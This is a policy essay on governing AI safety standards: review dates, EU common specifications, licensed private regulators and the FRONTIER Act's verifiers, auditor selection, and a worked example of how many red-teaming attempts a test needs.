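A fixed review date requires a standards body to re-examine its standard, and certain events can trigger an earlier review. One such event might be a published attack that works on models that have passed the test. Missing the date needs to have a consequence, because the body may otherwise let it pass, as NIST apparently did with its own cryptographic rules.

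When a standard is overdue for review, a public notice saying so seems safer than automatic expiry. If standards expired unless the body renewed them, a developer that would prefer no standard would only have to stall the renewal. The body should withdraw a standard only when the test has failed.

The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed review rules of any pending bill. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the rules for developers' safety plans every year. Every two years, the Under Secretary would also review the thresholds that determine which models and companies the law covers, and publish the reasons for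 any decision.

In the two-year review, the Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with fewer, only Congress can extend the law to cover them.

### Common specifications

Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, propose taking Europe's most contested standards away from private committees. Under their "twin track" proposal, described in the university's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would keep writing standards that mainly make products work together or provide minimum levels of health and safety. The European Commission would preside over drafting where a product affects many kinds of people whose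 interests conflict with the provider's, or where protecting them is politically controversial, and would issue the result as a "common specification".

The AI Act already lets the European Commission adopt common specifications if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or fail to protect fundamental rights adequately, and no suitable standard is expected soon. Following one gives a company the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. The Ada Lovelace Institute also recommended using this power, and suggested that a proposed AI benchmarking institute could take up questions that JTC 21 avoids.

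The main advantage of having the Commission write the requirements itself is accountability. The European Ombudsman can investigate the Commission directly, but not CEN or CENELEC, and EU law gives the public a right to request the Commission's documents. Elected politicians can also hold the Commission to account for decisions such as how much discrimination a hiring program may show.

But the Commission would need people who understand AI testing, and many of them work for the companies on JTC 21. It could end up relying on the same experts in less formal meetings. Companies would also lobby over which track a standard belongs on, by describing a dispute about rights as one about making products work together. Yeung and Shaw acknowledge that somebody still has to work out the criteria for choosing between the tracks. Until then, whoever sorts the standards would have considerable power.

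### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, one of the companies that would be regulated, want private firms to do much of the regulating of AI. In their proposed "regulatory market", a government sets the required results and licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve them. Each AI company must hire one, but can choose which and can switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, while the threat of losing their licence is supposed to keep their standards up.

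Hadfield and Clark's main example is red-teaming for biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every developer of advanced models must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming firm. An expert panel would license firms that could give "high confidence" that a model does not help terrorists make certain toxins. The firms would invent and improve the tests. Hadfield and Clark argue that the private sector has the money and talent for this, and that governments are poor at developing such technology.

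Proponents of private AI regulators acknowledge the risk of capture, since a regulator that wants customers may help them cheat on the government's goals. They cite as warnings the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the US aviation regulator's weak oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They answer that a government can watch five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand companies, and that rival regulators have a reason to report one another. They accept that the government would still need its own technical experts.

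This works best when results are easy to measure. If one firm's self-driving cars crash twice as often as another's, the government can see which private regulator has failed. But biological attacks aided by an AI model would be so rare that a careless red-teaming firm and a careful one could both have perfect records for years. The panel would have to judge the firms by their methods, and a company that wanted an easier test would then try to influence the panel.

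The small number of developers adds to the risk of capture. Hadfield and Clark say competition among regulators will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. If five regulators shared six large developers, most would have only one customer and could hardly afford to lose it by failing its systems.

The FRONTIER Act would put a version of this idea into law. It covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether its safeguards against catastrophe were adequate. The bill includes several protections against capture:

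- Verifiers must report their sources of funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry.
- They send their reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same moment, at least every six months.
- The Under Secretary can order another assessment to check a result.
- A verifier loses its licence if its methods become obsolete, or if models it has approved turn out to be unsafe and it had not recommended an adequate remedy.

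The developer still picks the verifier, though. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except claims for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Without this protection, few firms would assess a dangerous model, because one mistake could bankrupt them. But Hadfield and Clark point out that the credit rating agencies had a similar shield. Unlike the agencies, the verifiers would have formal government oversight, so much depends on the new Under Secretary's staff. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticises the bill on this point and notes that the bill would stop states from passing new laws on third-party audits, so they could not make up for a weak federal office.

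The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in committee in September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Illinois's legislature has passed its own requirement for independent audits, SB 315, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

### Who chooses the auditor

A developer that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. Auditors would then not have to please developers to get work, and new auditing firms could enter the market without courting the large developers.

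The opt-in fee is the main weakness, because a developer that expects a harsh audit can stay out, and one that pays a large share of the fees can threaten to leave. Compulsory fees would solve this but would be harder to get through Congress. The clearinghouse would also become a target for capture, because its minimum standards would decide what counts as a competent red-teaming test. It would need to publish drafts and record its reasons like any other standard-setting body. Garcia and Siegel Singh also worry about political pressure, because they think recent Supreme Court rulings have made federal agencies less independent.

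A second proposal, by Mingyan Liu in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), addresses Executive Order 14409, under which the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres work under government contracts that restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. Liu answers the complaint that another assessor would cause delay by pointing out that the centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

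This would protect the process from developers better than from the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. A centre that relies on the department's contracts may hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark is wrong. Publishing how often officials overruled the assessors would help, without revealing any test questions.

Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria, based on what an organisation does, for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive models early. Officials could then explain why one hospital network qualified and another did not. Loose criteria would still let officials choose favourites, so NIST would also need to publish its reasons for refusals.

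Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the end of September 2026, after meeting President Trump. It includes independent audits, internal controls and a board-level committee to review progress, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The White House announced no means of enforcing the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding" and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described as a start.

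A public promise has some value because journalists and investors can ask whether a company has kept it. But "audit" can mean anything from reading a company's policies to attacking its models for a month. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" to standardise what auditors can and cannot conclude. Without something like this scale and a neutral way to choose auditors, a signatory could keep its promise with an audit that checks very little.

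### Objections and replies

Developers release new models every few months, and one round of public comment can take two months. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act argue that it avoids this delay by licensing verifiers instead of fixing a test in law. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, makes this argument, as does Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification. Licensing is a good answer to the delay, but it leaves the choice of test to the verifiers. The public could comment on the licensing rules, which *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says are due within 180 days. But the bill's licensing provisions do not require anyone to publish the benchmarks that each verifier proposes.

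Procedural safeguards differ greatly in how long they take. Comment rounds and appeals take months, but a drafter needs only a few minutes to record who proposed a number. A standards body that needs to act quickly could issue an interim standard with full records and a review date, and take comments while it is in use. It could also replace the test questions every month without reopening the procedure.

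Openness about testing could help attackers, or let developers train their models to pass the tests. The usual proposal is to publish the procedure and withhold the test items. Readers would learn how many attempts testers make, who marks the answers and what counts as a failure, but would not see the questions or successful attacks. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested a public catalogue of methods and findings, with exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous material. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that redacts part of an assessment must describe what it removed and why, and certain officials can ask the Under Secretary to check the redactions.

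This answers most of the objection, but a few procedural details, such as the pass mark for hacking ability, are also sensitive. The body could show those only to reviewers with security clearances, as long as it publishes who they are or at least how it chose them.

The shortage of independent experts is harder to deal with. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists rapid growth in the number of auditors among the conditions for its plan. Many people who know how to attack an advanced model have worked for a developer, so a strict ban on past ties might leave a committee with almost no members. A more practical rule would have members disclose their ties and step aside when a former employer's proposal comes up. Many clauses also need a different kind of expert. For example, a statistician who has never trained a language model can tell whether a sample is too small. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's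 auditors report each year on how many verifiers exist and how independent they are, which would at least show whether the shortage was easing.

Some critics doubt that participation changes anything, since a charity may spend two years on a committee, lose every argument and still be listed as a contributor. The Ada Lovelace Institute partly shares this doubt. Most people at its civil society workshop did not feel confident enough to contribute actively because they knew little about AI or European standards. The institute concluded that more participation was worth funding but would probably not provide the legal and political guidance that the standards lacked, so it also recommended common specifications.

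If the committee has to publish what it did with each proposal and its reasons, anyone can compare how developers' proposals fared with everyone else's. Counting accepted proposals could mislead, because a committee can accept fifty spelling corrections and reject the one change that mattered. A charity can also use the published answers to judge whether taking part is worth its time. If it finds it has no influence, it can leave and cite the record to explain why.

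### One proposal, followed through the safeguards

Suppose a government agency is drafting a red-teaming standard with a committee of 15. A developer with one seat proposes that testers make at least 100 attempts for each type of harm. Its reasons sound fair: people have to read every answer, and start-ups cannot afford more attempts. But if a failure happens once in 500 attempts, a test of that size would miss it more than 80% of the time.

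| Safeguard | What happens to the proposal | Does it catch the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Seat limit | The developer has one seat, and small firms may support it because they want cheaper tests | No |
| Public lists | Members see that a consultant who backed the proposal works for the developer | No, but they look harder |
| Recorded origin and reason | The developer must state which failures the test would miss | Yes, if the form asks for a figure |
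| Independent technical review | A statistician checks the figure | Yes |
| Paid participation | A consumer group can hire the statistician, and a start-up can report its real costs | Indirectly |
| Published draft with answers | Outsiders object, and the agency has to reply | Probably |
| Staff able to reject advice | An official can refuse the clause | Only if somebody has explained the problem |
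| Appeal | The panel can act if the agency ignored the objection or made a mistake | Sometimes |
| Review date and triggers | The agency reopens the clause after a model that passed gives dangerous help | Yes, but after the harm |

The record needs the fewest resources of these checks and is probably the most useful. To complete it, the developer would have to write that 100 attempts reliably catch a failure only if it occurs at least about 3% of the time. A member with no training in statistics can see that this is a poor standard for testing whether a model will help someone make poison gas. The statistician might then notice that the proposal does not define an attempt, so testers could ask five questions 20 times each and count that as 100 attempts.

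Having a program mark the answers first could address the developer's point about cost. About 1,500 independent attempts would give a 95% chance of catching the one-in-500 failure, and reading all the answers at two minutes each would take 50 hours. If the program flagged 5% of them, people would have 75 to read, which would take two and a half hours. Testers would first have to try the program on answers that people had already judged, to see whether it missed real failures. The start-up on the committee could say whether it could afford this.

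Even with these safeguards, the committee's members could read the record, hear the statistician and still vote to keep the number at 100. An appeal would probably fail because they had followed the rules and made no arithmetic errors. An official would then need the authority to refuse the clause and enough knowledge to defend the refusal.

The official should also be willing to accept a low number when there is a good reason. If the developer meant 100 attempts by skilled attackers, its proposal might be stricter than one requiring 1,500 automated attempts. But if the developer replaces the figure with "a sufficient number of attempts", the committee should ask which failures the new wording would miss.
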